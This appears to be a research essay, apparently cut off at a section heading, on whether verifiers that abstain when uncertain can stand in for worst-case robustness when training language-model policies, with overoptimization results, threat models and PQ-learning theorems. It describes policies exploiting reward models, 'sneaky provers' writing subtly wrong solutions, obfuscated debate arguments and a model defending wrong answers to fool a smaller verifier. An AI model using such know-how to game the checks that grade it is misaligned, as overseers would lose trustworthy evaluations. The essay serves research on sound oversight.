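# Verifiers that abstain when uncertain, and whether they can replace worst-case robustness

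## Verifiers, policies and the option to withhold a verdict

Developers train language models partly on judgments from other models or programs. The model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer, a proof or an argument. A verifier judges it, and training makes well-judged outputs more likely. The verifier can be anything from a script that compares a number with an answer key to a large language model that grades proofs. Developers use verifiers because people cannot read everything a policy writes and, on hard questions, cannot always tell whether it is right.

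A verifier can accept a wrong output (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). False positives are the main worry, because a policy that earns approval for a wrong output will produce more like it. One remedy would be worst-case robustness, meaning that the verifier is right about every output the policy could submit. No one has built such a verifier for arguments in ordinary prose. A more modest remedy is abstention, in which the verifier gives no verdict when it is uncertain or when an argument looks unlike those it was trained on. Whether abstention can replace worst-case robustness depends on how policies come to exploit verifiers.

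### Selecting and training against a verifier

The simplest use of a verifier leaves the policy unchanged. In best-of-n sampling, a developer draws n outputs from the policy and keeps the one that the verifier scores highest. How much this helps depends on the verifier. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested this with 32 sampled answers to each of 512 grade-school word problems. A perfect verifier picked a correct answer for 77.2% of the problems, the share that had at least one correct answer among the 32. A verifier that checked only the answer's format got 21.3%, barely above the 20.9% that the policy scored without selection. Taking the most common answer, which needs no verifier, gave 45.5%.

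Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy produces outputs, the verifier scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy's parameters in small steps so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. After thousands of steps the policy may write things it would hardly ever have written at the start. To hold it back, developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the score. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, use the standard form, in which the reward for answer $a$ to prompt $q$ is

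$$R(q,a) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(a \mid q)}.$$

Here $R$ is the verifier's score, $\pi$ is the current policy, $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the policy before training, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer ten times as likely, the penalty for that answer is about $2.3\beta$.

The average of that logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is also the usual measure of how strongly a policy has been optimized. For best-of-n it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which grows slowly, from about 6 at n = 1,000 to about 10 at n = 60,000. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning needs far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. In their runs,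 the KL penalty worked much like stopping early. It did not improve the quality that the policy reached at a given divergence, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

### What a reward model learns from comparisons

Many verifiers return a number instead of a yes or no. Such a verifier is a reward model, and it usually learns from pairs of outputs in which a person has marked the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns these choices into scores. It assumes that each output $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$ and that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. Writing $p_i = e^{r_i}$ gives

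$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 gives the higher-scoring option an 88% chance. Training then adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the derivation. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people compared short film clips of an agent's behaviour. The researchers allowed for a constant rate of human error, even when one clip was obviously better. They also fitted several predictors, each to its own resampled copy of the data. Several verifiers of this kind, trained separately, form an ensemble.

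The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to every score would change nothing, so a score of zero has no meaning of its own and does not mean "don't know". The fitted model also returns a score for any text, including text unlike anything in its comparisons, and nobody can tell from the score whether it is based on thousands of similar comparisons or none. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data, and more data would reduce it. It differs from the uncertainty that remains when two raters disagree about a pair. Researchers often use disagreement among the models in an ensemble as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty.

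### Why optimization finds the errors

Suppose a verifier's score is the true quality of an output plus an independent error. Picking the output with the highest score then favours high quality, but it also favours large errors that raise the score. Gao and colleagues work this out for normally distributed quality $X$ and error $Z$. Expected true quality still rises with the score, but only by a fraction $\mathrm{Var}(X)/(\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z))$ of the rise in score, which is half when the variances are equal.

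Their experimental results were worse than that. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the "gold" model) as the ground truth. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for 100,000 pairs of outputs. As they optimized against a proxy, the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell, while the proxy's own score kept rising, a pattern called overoptimization. Under best-of-n, the gold score followed $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that depend on the proxy. This curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. Under reinforcement learning, the curve was $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$.

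Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs that differ from the reward model's training data. If longer answers are always better in the training pairs, the reward model learns to reward length, and a policy trained on its scores keeps adding length long after it has stopped helping. They did not expect the models of 2022 to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and they caution that their curves may not hold for policies capable of doing so.

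More comparison data raises the ceiling, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a simplified setting in which the quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that no policy can improve on its starting point by more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

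where $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may spend, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, more optimization does not raise the bound on true quality, and they advise against letting $K$ grow faster than $\log(pM)$. Squaring a large number of comparisons lifts the data ceiling by only about 40%. The square-root-of-a-logarithm shape also fitted their experiments well, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion.

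This already limits what abstaining on unfamiliar outputs could achieve. It might keep a policy away from outputs where the verifier has no data, but it does nothing about the verifier's errors on ordinary-looking outputs, and selection picks out those errors too.

### Worst-case robustness and the threat model

A verifier is worst-case robust if its verdicts are correct on every input an adversary may submit, not just on typical inputs. This definition is incomplete without a threat model, which states what the adversary may submit. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, say that researchers should specify the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows about the system and what the attacker is allowed to do. The attacker may be limited to changes that no human could notice, limited to changes that preserve the content, or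 free to submit any input.

Gilmer and colleagues also consider whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker settles on a method before the defender builds a model, the defender can collect samples of the attack and learn to detect them. But if the attack depends on the defender's model, there is no fixed distribution of attacks to detect. They cite Carlini and Wagner, who broke many published detection methods with attacks of this kind. A policy in reinforcement learning is like an attacker who adapts to the defender, because it gets a score for every output and training moves it towards whatever scores well. This holds even if the policy has no aim of deceiving anyone and no access to the verifier's parameters.

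For image classifiers, researchers settled on an artificial but workable threat model in which the attacker may alter each pixel of a photograph by a small amount, typically at most 8/255 of the full range. Changes this small don't alter what the photograph shows, so the right label stays the same across the permitted set, and a defender can search that set by computer or sometimes prove a bound over it. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, regard robustness to such changes as necessary but far from sufficient, and say that even this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved after a decade. They see no comparable bound for language models, where researchers almost always let the attacker write anything and have no agreed standard for what counts as a valid attack.

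Rando and colleagues mostly have in mind attacks that elicit harmful text, where any input that works is a success. For arguments, distance between texts is the wrong quantity to use because it doesn't track validity. Flipping one inequality sign can make a valid proof invalid, while rewording the whole proof can leave it valid. A set of small edits around a correct argument therefore contains wrong arguments and leaves out most correct restatements.

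Formal proof languages have something like a complete list of possible errors. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) sorts failed proofs into definite categories, such as applying a rule to a formula that nobody has assumed or derived, or to formulas of the wrong shape. For proofs written in prose, there are only rough groupings. *ProofVerifier* (2026) identifies three common failure modes from a manual reading of 97 wrong proofs and presents them as a coarse diagnostic. One omission can make a long competition proof fail, and according to *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), it remains difficult to diagnose which types of mistake a language model can detect.

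In AI debate, two models argue over an answer before a weaker judge. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims so hard that the honest debater cannot find the flaw, even though both know there is one. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) presents a protocol that mitigates the problem and is useful where questions break down into subclaims in a sufficiently stable way. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents another, with worst-case guarantees for a stronger kind of equilibrium. Worst-case results about arguments are therefore possible, but these depend on the rules of a game between two debaters and do not carry over to a lone verifier that reads a finished argument.

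Testing a verifier against particular attackers also cannot establish worst-case robustness. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a language model defended deliberately wrong answers to difficult science questions, and a smaller model, acting as verifier, accepted 12 of 198. It accepted 18 of 198 when the defending model was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and that the defence should stay convincing. The researchers point out that testing two strategies does not bound what every adaptive prover could do.

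### A right verdict or none

Allowing a verifier to abstain relaxes the requirement, because it must now either be right or abstain on each permitted input. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed an image contest with this rule. A defender's model answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers see its code and parameters and may submit any image that a panel of people unanimously labels a bird or unanimously labels a bicycle. The defence is broken if the model mislabels even one of these images, and wins if it survives 90 days. The model may abstain on any number of attackers' images, but it must correctly label 80% of a private set of ordinary images, which prevents it from abstaining on everything.

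Abstention is attractive for arguments because the verifier would not have to find the flaw. It would only have to detect that an argument lies outside what it judges reliably, perhaps because nothing in its training data resembles it. Detecting that lack of resemblance, without judging correctness, is called novelty detection. But arguments are harder than the contest in two ways. People can label any picture of a bird at a glance, but they cannot settle the hard arguments. The contest also did not penalize the defender for abstaining on an attack, whereas a policy in training has to receive some reward for each output. Even with abstention allowed, the requirement is still a worst-case one, since a single confident error violates it. Brown and colleagues note that classifiers often report high confidence in blatant errors, so trusting a model only when it is very sure does not by itself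 protect against them.

Abstention can be hard or soft. A hard abstainer returns a separate third answer, as the language-model judge in *Trust or Escalate* (2024) does whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. Doubtful cases can then go to a stronger judge, as in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), or to a second mode of evaluation, as in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026). *Audit-First VAPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the third answer in training and skips the proposed update when the verdict is withheld.

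Soft abstention lowers the score in proportion to the verifier's uncertainty instead of withholding it. The amount subtracted is the uncertainty penalty. Coste and colleagues take an ensemble's average score and subtract a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance among its members' scores. They also tested a rule that uses the ensemble's lowest score, and both rules reduced overoptimization in their experiments. Suppose five reward models give answer A the scores 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2, and all five give answer B a 1. The plain average favors A, by 2 to 1. The variance for A is 4, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ its score drops to 0 and B wins. B also wins under the lowest-score rule. If all five models had made the same mistake and given A a 3, the variance would have been zero and the penalty would not have lowered A's score.

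A policy can also abstain. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), the policy receives a reward of 1 for a correct number, 0 for "I don't know" and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer (here $\lambda$ is the penalty for errors), so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the policy's chance of being right exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. The grader in that setup has the answer key, whereas in the proposal discussed here the grader itself is uncertain.

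### Coverage, selective risk and an invented example

Two numbers describe a hard abstainer. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, write it as a classifier $f$ together with a selection function $g$ that equals 1 where the classifier answers and 0 where it abstains. Coverage is the share of inputs that get a verdict, and selective risk is the error rate among those inputs:

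$$\text{coverage} = E[g(x)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{E[g(x)]},$$

where $y$ is the true label and $\ell$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Neither number means much alone, because a verifier that almost never answers will make few errors. On a standard set of small photographs, Geifman and El-Yaniv could guarantee an error rate of 1%, with 99.9% confidence, while still answering for more than 78% of the images. The guarantee assumes that later inputs come from the same distribution as the sample used to set the threshold. A policy in training changes that distribution as it learns, and Hu and colleagues accordingly require a fresh certificate whenever the source of the outputs or the verifier changes.

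The following figures are invented. A verifier reads 1,000 arguments, most of them in a form familiar from its training data.

| Form | Truth | Arguments | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Correct | 500 | 450 |
| Familiar | Wrong | 300 | 20 |
| Unfamiliar | Correct | 100 | 90 |
| Unfamiliar | Wrong | 100 | 60 |

Without abstention, the verifier accepts 620 arguments, of which 80 (12.9%) are wrong. Sixty of those 80 are among the 200 unfamiliar arguments. If the verifier abstains on all 200, coverage falls to 80% and it accepts 470 arguments, of which 20 (4.3%) are wrong. But it also stops accepting 90 correct arguments. Selective risk, which also counts false negatives, falls less sharply, from 14% (140 errors in 1,000 verdicts) to 8.75% (70 in 800). For training, the share of wrong arguments among the accepted ones matters more, because the policy is rewarded for acceptance.

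These figures assume a fixed pile of arguments, but a policy trained against the abstaining verifier can change what it writes. Because the verifier never approves unfamiliar arguments, the policy has reason to write in the familiar form. Suppose it recasts the 100 wrong unfamiliar arguments that way. The result depends on why the verifier accepted 60 of them before it could abstain. If the unfamiliar form confused it, it now accepts about 7, the same rate as for other wrong arguments in familiar form, and 27 of 477 acceptances are wrong (5.7%). If it cannot detect the flaw in any form, it accepts all 60 again, and 80 of 530 acceptances are wrong (15.1%), which is worse than with no abstention. Coverage has also risen to 90%, so anyone watching that figure would think the verifier had improved.

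The 20 errors in the familiar region also matter, because they mean the verifier accepted one in 15 of the wrong arguments there. At that rate, if the policy can produce only wrong arguments for a question, best-of-n sampling with 32 independent attempts would get at least one accepted 89% of the time.

There is some evidence that wrong arguments can look familiar to a verifier. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that its grader sometimes gave high marks to solutions whose sections and lemmas mirrored the marking scheme, although the central claim was false. The grader was too harsh about as often as it was too generous, so these errors did not come from a general leniency. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) describes training a "sneaky prover" to write convincing but subtly incorrect solutions. The prover kept finding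 them, but it needed more and more training steps as the verifier learned from earlier rounds, which gives some hope that such solutions can at least be made harder to find. Both results concern mathematics. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) cautions that plausible arguments may be substantially harder for a judge to tell from sound ones where correctness is a matter of interpretation.

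The case for abstention therefore depends on whether it is easier to notice that an argument is unfamiliar than to judge whether it is correct, and whether this stays true once a policy benefits from making its arguments look familiar. It also depends on how the training algorithm handles the 200 arguments without a verdict. The algorithm could score them zero, penalize them or remove them from the training batch, and each choice would give the policy a different reason to write or avoid such arguments.

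## Theorems on learners that may abstain

Learning theorists have proved that a learner allowed to abstain can keep wrong verdicts rare even when an adversary chooses the inputs freely. The learner corresponds to the verifier, and the adversary to the policy. These theorems are the strongest theoretical case for abstaining verifiers because they don't require a list of possible attacks or a limit on how far an input may lie from the training data. But their assumptions hold more easily for points on a line than for arguments in prose.

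### PQ learning

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, give two reasons why a learner that must always answer will fail on arbitrary inputs. First, an input may be so unlike the training data that the data don't determine its label. Second, an adversary who finds one input that the classifier gets wrong can submit it repeatedly until most of the classifier's answers are wrong. A policy being trained against a verifier does much the same when it finds an output that the verifier wrongly accepts.

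Abstention does not solve the second problem if the learner decides in advance where to abstain. Goldwasser and colleagues showed this with images of eight handwritten lowercase letters. Their adversary took one misread image of each letter and made 3,000 copies, changing a single pixel slightly in each. They tested SelectiveNet, a leading selective classifier of the time, which decides where to abstain without using the test inputs. SelectiveNet's reported error rate was 0.81% on a test set that mixed in capital letters and 76.78% on the set with the repeated errors. A simple version of their method, which uses the unlabelled test inputs to decide where to abstain, kept errors low on both sets while abstaining on few ordinary letters.

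Their formal model is called PQ learning. Labelled examples come from a distribution $P$, and test inputs come from another distribution $Q$, which can be anything at all. A fixed but unknown function $f$ gives the correct label, 0 or 1, for every input. The learner knows only that $f$ belongs to some class of functions $C$. From $n$ labelled examples and $n$ unlabelled test inputs, it must produce a classifier $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs on which it gives verdicts. Two numbers measure the result:

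$$\text{err}_Q = \Pr_{x \sim Q}[h(x) \neq f(x) \text{ and } x \in S], \qquad \text{abs}_P = \Pr_{x \sim P}[x \notin S].$$

Given enough examples, a PQ learner bounds the sum of two probabilities: that it answers wrongly on an example from the test distribution $Q$, and that it abstains on an example from the training distribution $P$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the sum is below any chosen $\epsilon$, for every $P$, every $Q$ and every target function $f$ in the class.

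The definition limits abstention only on $P$. No learner can guarantee a low abstention rate on $Q$, because if $Q$ is far from $P$, abstaining on nearly every input may be correct. The abstention rate on $Q$ is at most $\text{abs}_P$ plus the total variation distance between the distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The error rate includes abstained inputs in its denominator, while selective risk excludes them. A verifier that abstains on 98% of a policy's outputs and wrongly approves the other 2% has an $\text{err}_Q$ of 2% and a selective risk of 100%.

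The number of examples needed depends on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class. A class shatters a set of inputs if its functions can produce every possible labelling of those inputs with 0s and 1s. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, the functions that label one interval of the number line 1 and everything else 0 have VC dimension 2. They shatter any two points, but no interval can include the outer two of three points and leave out the middle one. A class with a low VC dimension cannot fit arbitrary labels on many points, so if one of its functions fits a lot of data, that is good evidence that it will also fit new data from the same source.

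### Rejectron

Goldwasser and colleagues speak of "rejecting" an input where this account says "abstaining", and they call their algorithm Rejectron. It works as follows.

1. Fit a classifier $h$ to the labelled examples. Because $f$ is in the class and the labels are correct, $h$ can get all of them right.
2. Search the class for a classifier $c$ that agrees with $h$ on every labelled example but disagrees with it on as many as possible of the test inputs that still get a verdict.
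3. If those disagreements cover more than a share $\epsilon$ of all the test inputs, abstain from now on wherever the two differ, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and use $h$ wherever the algorithm has not decided to abstain.

When the algorithm stops, $h$ gives wrong verdicts on at most $\epsilon$ of the test inputs. This is because the true function $f$ fits the labelled examples, so it is one of the candidates in step 2. If $h$ were still giving wrong verdicts on more than $\epsilon$ of the test inputs, $f$ would disagree with it on all of those, and the algorithm would continue. Each round removes more than $\epsilon$ of the test inputs, so there are fewer than $1/\epsilon$ rounds. The algorithm never abstains on a labelled example, because every $c$ agreed with $h$ on all of them. Since the labelled examples came from $P$, it will also rarely abstain on new inputs from $P$, as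 long as the VC dimension is small compared with $n$.

Step 2 needs only a routine that finds the classifier with the fewest errors on a given dataset. The learner builds an artificial dataset that contains each labelled example $n+1$ times, with $h$'s label. It also contains each remaining test input once, with the opposite of $h$'s label. The classifier with the fewest errors on this dataset is the required $c$.

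For a class of VC dimension $d$, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error rate on $Q$ is at most $2\epsilon^*$ and the abstention rate on $P$ is at most $\epsilon^*$, where

$$\epsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d \ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8 \ln (16/\delta)}{n}.$$

For a class of VC dimension 10 and a failure probability of 1%, the bounds are about 20% for errors and 10% for abstentions with 100,000 labelled examples and as many test inputs. With a million of each, they fall to 6.8% and 3.4%. Both rates shrink as $\sqrt{d/n}$, so halving them takes about four times as much data. When test inputs come from $P$ itself, ordinary learning theory gives an error rate that shrinks faster, roughly as $d/n$. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for some classes no algorithm can improve on the $\sqrt{d/n}$ rate.

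A second version of the theorem replaces $Q$ with an adversary. The learner fits $h$, and a set of test inputs is drawn from $P$. The adversary, who knows the labelled examples, the test inputs, $f$, $h$ and the algorithm, can replace any number of the test inputs with any inputs it chooses. The learner then decides where to abstain. In the example with a million inputs, the error rate on the altered set and the abstention rate on the original inputs are both at most about 2%. Unlike the detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke, the learner acts after the attack and can use the altered set as data.

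*Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends abstention from single inputs to sequences of actions. It describes SeqRejectron, an imitation learning algorithm in which the learner copies an expert's behaviour and must recognize when conditions have changed too much to continue.

### Abstention at a fixed cost

PQ learning keeps two separate accounts, one for errors and one for abstentions. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, merge them by charging a fixed cost $\alpha$ for each abstention and 1 for each wrong verdict. If the learner abstains on test input $x_i$ with probability $a_i$, its average loss is

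$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( a_i\,\alpha + (1-a_i)\,\mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \neq f(x_i)] \Big).$$

The learner cannot compute this because $f$ is unknown, but $f$ must fit the labelled examples. The learner therefore picks the abstention probabilities that minimize the largest loss implied by any function in the class that fits those examples. The true loss can't be larger than this maximum, since $f$ is one of these functions. A simpler rule would be to abstain wherever two of these functions disagree, but Kalai and Kanade point out that this rule can abstain on every test input even when $P$ and $Q$ are the same.

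The expected loss is at most

$$\alpha \cdot \mathrm{TV}(P,Q) + \frac{2d\log_2 3n}{n},$$

where TV is the total variation distance. With a VC dimension of 10 and a million examples, the second term is only 0.04%. If an abstention costs a tenth as much as an error and the distance is 0.3, the loss is at most about 3%, nearly all of it the price of abstaining. An adversarial version charges $\alpha$ for the share of inputs that the adversary altered, as though someone had told the learner which ones they were. The error term shrinks as $d/n$ and not as $\sqrt{d/n}$ because the learner no longer has to limit abstentions on $P$ separately.

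Kalai and Kanade also prove a bound that shows when optimization against a verifier makes abstention necessary. If no input is more than $k$ times as likely under $Q$ as under $P$, the first term disappears and the second grows by a factor of $k$. Best-of-32 sampling meets this condition with $k = 32$ if the labelled arguments came from the same policy on the same kind of prompts, because picking one of 32 samples cannot make any output more than 32 times as likely. In the running example the loss is then at most 1.4%. Reinforcement learning can shift the distribution much further. With scores between 0 and 1 and a KL penalty of strength $\beta = 0.1$, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward may produce some outputs $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as often as the original policy. Multiplying the error term by 22,000 makes the bound useless, so a guarantee then requires abstaining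 and accepting the loss that abstentions add.

The same paper also covers numerical predictions, which are closer to what a reward model returns. Its efficient algorithm is for linear regression, so it would apply to a reward model only if the correct score were, on average, a linear function of fixed features of the output.

### Inputs that arrive one at a time

Both of these methods need a whole set of test inputs before they can respond. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that must respond to each input as it comes. In each of $T$ rounds, an adversary either injects an input of its choice or lets through one drawn from $P$. The learner is not told which. It answers 0 or 1 or abstains, and then sees the correct label. A wrong answer always counts against it, but an abstention counts only if the input was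 drawn from $P$.

Thresholds show why abstaining helps. Suppose the correct label is 1 for every number above some unknown cutoff between 0 and 1, and 0 for every number below it. The examples seen so far leave a gap between the highest number labelled 0 and the lowest labelled 1. An adversary can place every input in this gap, and a learner that has to guess may be wrong every time. The Littlestone dimension measures how many mistakes an adversary can force this way, and it is infinite for thresholds even though their VC dimension is only 1. A learner that abstains in the gap makes no mistakes. On average, it abstains on at most about $2\log T$ natural inputs over $T$ rounds, or 28 in a million, because a natural input rarely lands in the gap left by earlier ones.

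Abstaining whenever the label is uncertain doesn't work for richer classes. If the positive inputs can form two separate intervals and only one has appeared in the data, the other could be anywhere, and a learner that answers only when certain may abstain on almost every new input. The algorithm of Goel and colleagues therefore sometimes answers when uncertain and learns from its mistakes. It keeps track of the functions that still fit the data and measures the remaining uncertainty by the probability that they shatter $k$ random inputs from $P$. When a new input arrives, the learner computes what this probability would become under each of the two labels. If both values are at least 60% of the current one, it abstains. Otherwise it answers with the label that leaves the larger value. A wrong answer then cuts the probability by at least 40%, which limits the number of wrong answers. The algorithm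 starts at $k = d$ and moves to smaller $k$ as the uncertainty falls. On average, it makes at most $d^2 \log T$ mistakes and abstains on at most $6d$ natural inputs.

*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) improves the earlier result by combining all values of $k$ into one weighted sum. With a VC dimension of 10 and a million rounds, the new bound is about 480 mistakes and an average of at most two abstentions on natural inputs. The earlier figures were about 1,380 and 60. The new bound holds however many inputs the adversary injects, even if the adversary reacts to every verdict.

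These results assume that the learner knows $P$ exactly. If it doesn't, the achievable guarantees are much weaker. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) gives a class of VC dimension 1 for which every learner's mistakes and wrongful abstentions together grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{T}$. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gives the first guarantee for all classes of finite VC dimension, but against an adversary that fixes its inputs beforehand. Blanchard and colleagues establish the exact trade-off for that adversary, in which a learner that allows on the order of $T^a$ mistakes must accept on the order of $dT^{1-a}$ wrongful abstentions. When $P$ is unknown and the adversary reacts to verdicts, as a policy in training does, the known guarantees cover only classes with extra structure, such as linear classifiers.

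### Computation

Rejectron runs quickly only if its search step does. Kalai and Kanade note that finding the classifier with the fewest errors is NP-hard even for some very simple classes, so researchers do not expect a fast algorithm that always succeeds. In practice, a developer would train a neural network for the search step, with no guarantee of finding the best candidate.

A different algorithm would not remove the difficulty in general. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026) explain in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* that, without assumptions about $P$, PQ learning even of conjunctions (rules that require several features to be present together) is as hard as learning DNF formulas (conjunctions joined with "or") from random examples. Learning DNF formulas this way is an old open problem that most researchers believe is intractable.

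Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* by assuming that the training inputs follow a standard distribution, such as a Gaussian. Their algorithm looks for a low-degree polynomial whose average square is far larger on the test inputs than on the training distribution. It abstains where the polynomial is very large, then repeats the search. Nearly all the test inputs in such a region come from outside the training distribution, so the learner seldom abstains on inputs from the training distribution. For halfspaces, which divide the space of inputs with a flat boundary, the running time is $m^{O(\log 1/\epsilon)}$ with $m$ features, whereas earlier algorithms took time exponential in a power of $m$. "Tolerant" in the title refers to a related problem in which the learner accepts or refuses the whole test set.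 Earlier algorithms for that problem could refuse because of a tiny shift, while the new ones accept moderate shifts.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues weaken the conditions on the class. They give the first quasipolynomial-time algorithm for DNF formulas on uniformly random inputs, where quasipolynomial time is only somewhat slower than polynomial. Their filter also uses the learned classifier's outputs. But all these speed-ups depend on $P$ having a convenient mathematical form, and there is no reason to think that collections of written arguments have one.

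### What the assumptions mean for arguments

The theorems require a known class of limited complexity that contains the correct way to judge, and nobody can write down such a class for arguments in prose. The functions that a large language model can represent might include something close to correct judgment, but that class is enormous. If its VC dimension were one million, Rejectron would need about 180 billion labelled arguments to reach the bounds it reaches with one million arguments when the dimension is 10. Large networks often generalize far better than their VC dimension suggests, so far fewer arguments may be enough in practice, but the theorem would not justify trusting a verifier trained on that smaller number.

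A smaller class might not contain a classifier that judges correctly, and then the key step of the proof fails. Rejectron abstains only where some classifier in the class fits the labels and disagrees with $h$. If every classifier that fits the labels accepts a misleading argument, the verifier approves it however often the policy repeats it. An ensemble of reward models has the same weakness, but Rejectron is a stricter test. It searches the whole class for the member that disagrees most with $h$ on the policy's current outputs, while an ensemble relies on a few separately trained models happening to differ.

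Errors in the labels also weaken the guarantees. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best function in the class is wrong on a share $\eta$ of cases, no learner can guarantee that the error and abstention rates are both below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$, which is 5% when $\eta$ is 2%. The positive results also weaken quickly. Suppose the best function disagrees with 1% of the training labels and is perfect on the test inputs, and the learner may abstain on 5% of inputs from $P$. The bound of Chandrasekaran and colleagues, which they describe as the sharpest known, then allows an error rate of 40%. Random errors are less harmful, because Rejectron can handle them with enough additional examples, provided the chance that a label flips is always below one half. But if raters consistently fall for the same misleading argument, their labels reflect what persuades them, and the theorem guarantees only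 that the verifier will agree with those raters.

Two other conditions suit policy training well. The correct label must depend only on the input, as it does when judging whether an argument is valid, since validity does not depend on who wrote the argument. The learner must also have access to the unlabelled test inputs before choosing where to abstain. This is hard to meet for a spam filter that has to act at once, but a developer training a policy has a whole batch of outputs before assigning any reward.

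The sequential model fits less well because it relies on correct labels during training. Blanchard and colleagues show that the learner does not need labels after it abstains, but it still has to find out when it has approved a wrong argument, and for hard arguments nobody may be able to tell. An unreported mistake does not reduce the learner's uncertainty, so the limit on the number of mistakes no longer applies.

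The batch version of the theorem still holds as the policy adapts, provided the developer reruns Rejectron on every batch. The proof of the error bound makes no assumption about where the batch came from, so the bound holds for each batch, whatever the policy has learned from earlier verdicts. If the policy finds a wrong argument that $h$ accepts, training will make such arguments more common. Once they exceed a share $\epsilon$ of the batch, $f$ itself disagrees with $h$ often enough to force another round of abstentions. An exploit therefore could not take over the batch, whereas it could with a fixed verifier. The developer may also add newly labelled policy outputs to the training examples, since Goldwasser and colleagues show that extra examples do no harm, even if an adversary picks them, as long as their labels are correct.

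The guarantee is less useful for training than these percentages suggest. Once the policy writes arguments unlike anything from $P$, the verifier can abstain on nearly all of them and still satisfy the theorem. Suppose it abstains on 97% of a batch, wrongly approves 2% and rightly approves 1%. The 2% error rate satisfies the bound from the example with a million inputs, but two-thirds of the approved arguments are wrong. The theorems also don't specify what reward an output should get when the verifier abstains.

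Part of the guarantee still holds if the class does not contain correct judgment. A classifier in the class may agree with $h$ on all the labelled arguments but disagree with it on some arguments in the batch. For each such classifier, the disputed arguments that still get a verdict when Rejectron stops make up at most a share $\epsilon$ of the batch, provided the search step succeeded. This protects against a policy that exploits the particular way $h$ happened to generalize, because another classifier that fits the same data would generalize differently and trigger an abstention. It does not protect against errors in the labels or errors that every classifier in the class would make.

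## Theory of detecting unusual inputs versus judging them

Rejectron decides where to abstain only after seeing a whole batch of inputs, and its guarantee requires that the correct judging function belong to a known class. Most proposals for abstaining verifiers are simpler and use a detector that checks one argument at a time and flags it if it seems unusual. This helps only if flagging is easier than judging. A theorem shows that it is barely easier for small changes to images. For unfamiliar arguments, whether flagging is easier depends on how far they lie from familiar ones and on whether someone picked them because they fool the verifier.

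### A robust detector yields a robust classifier

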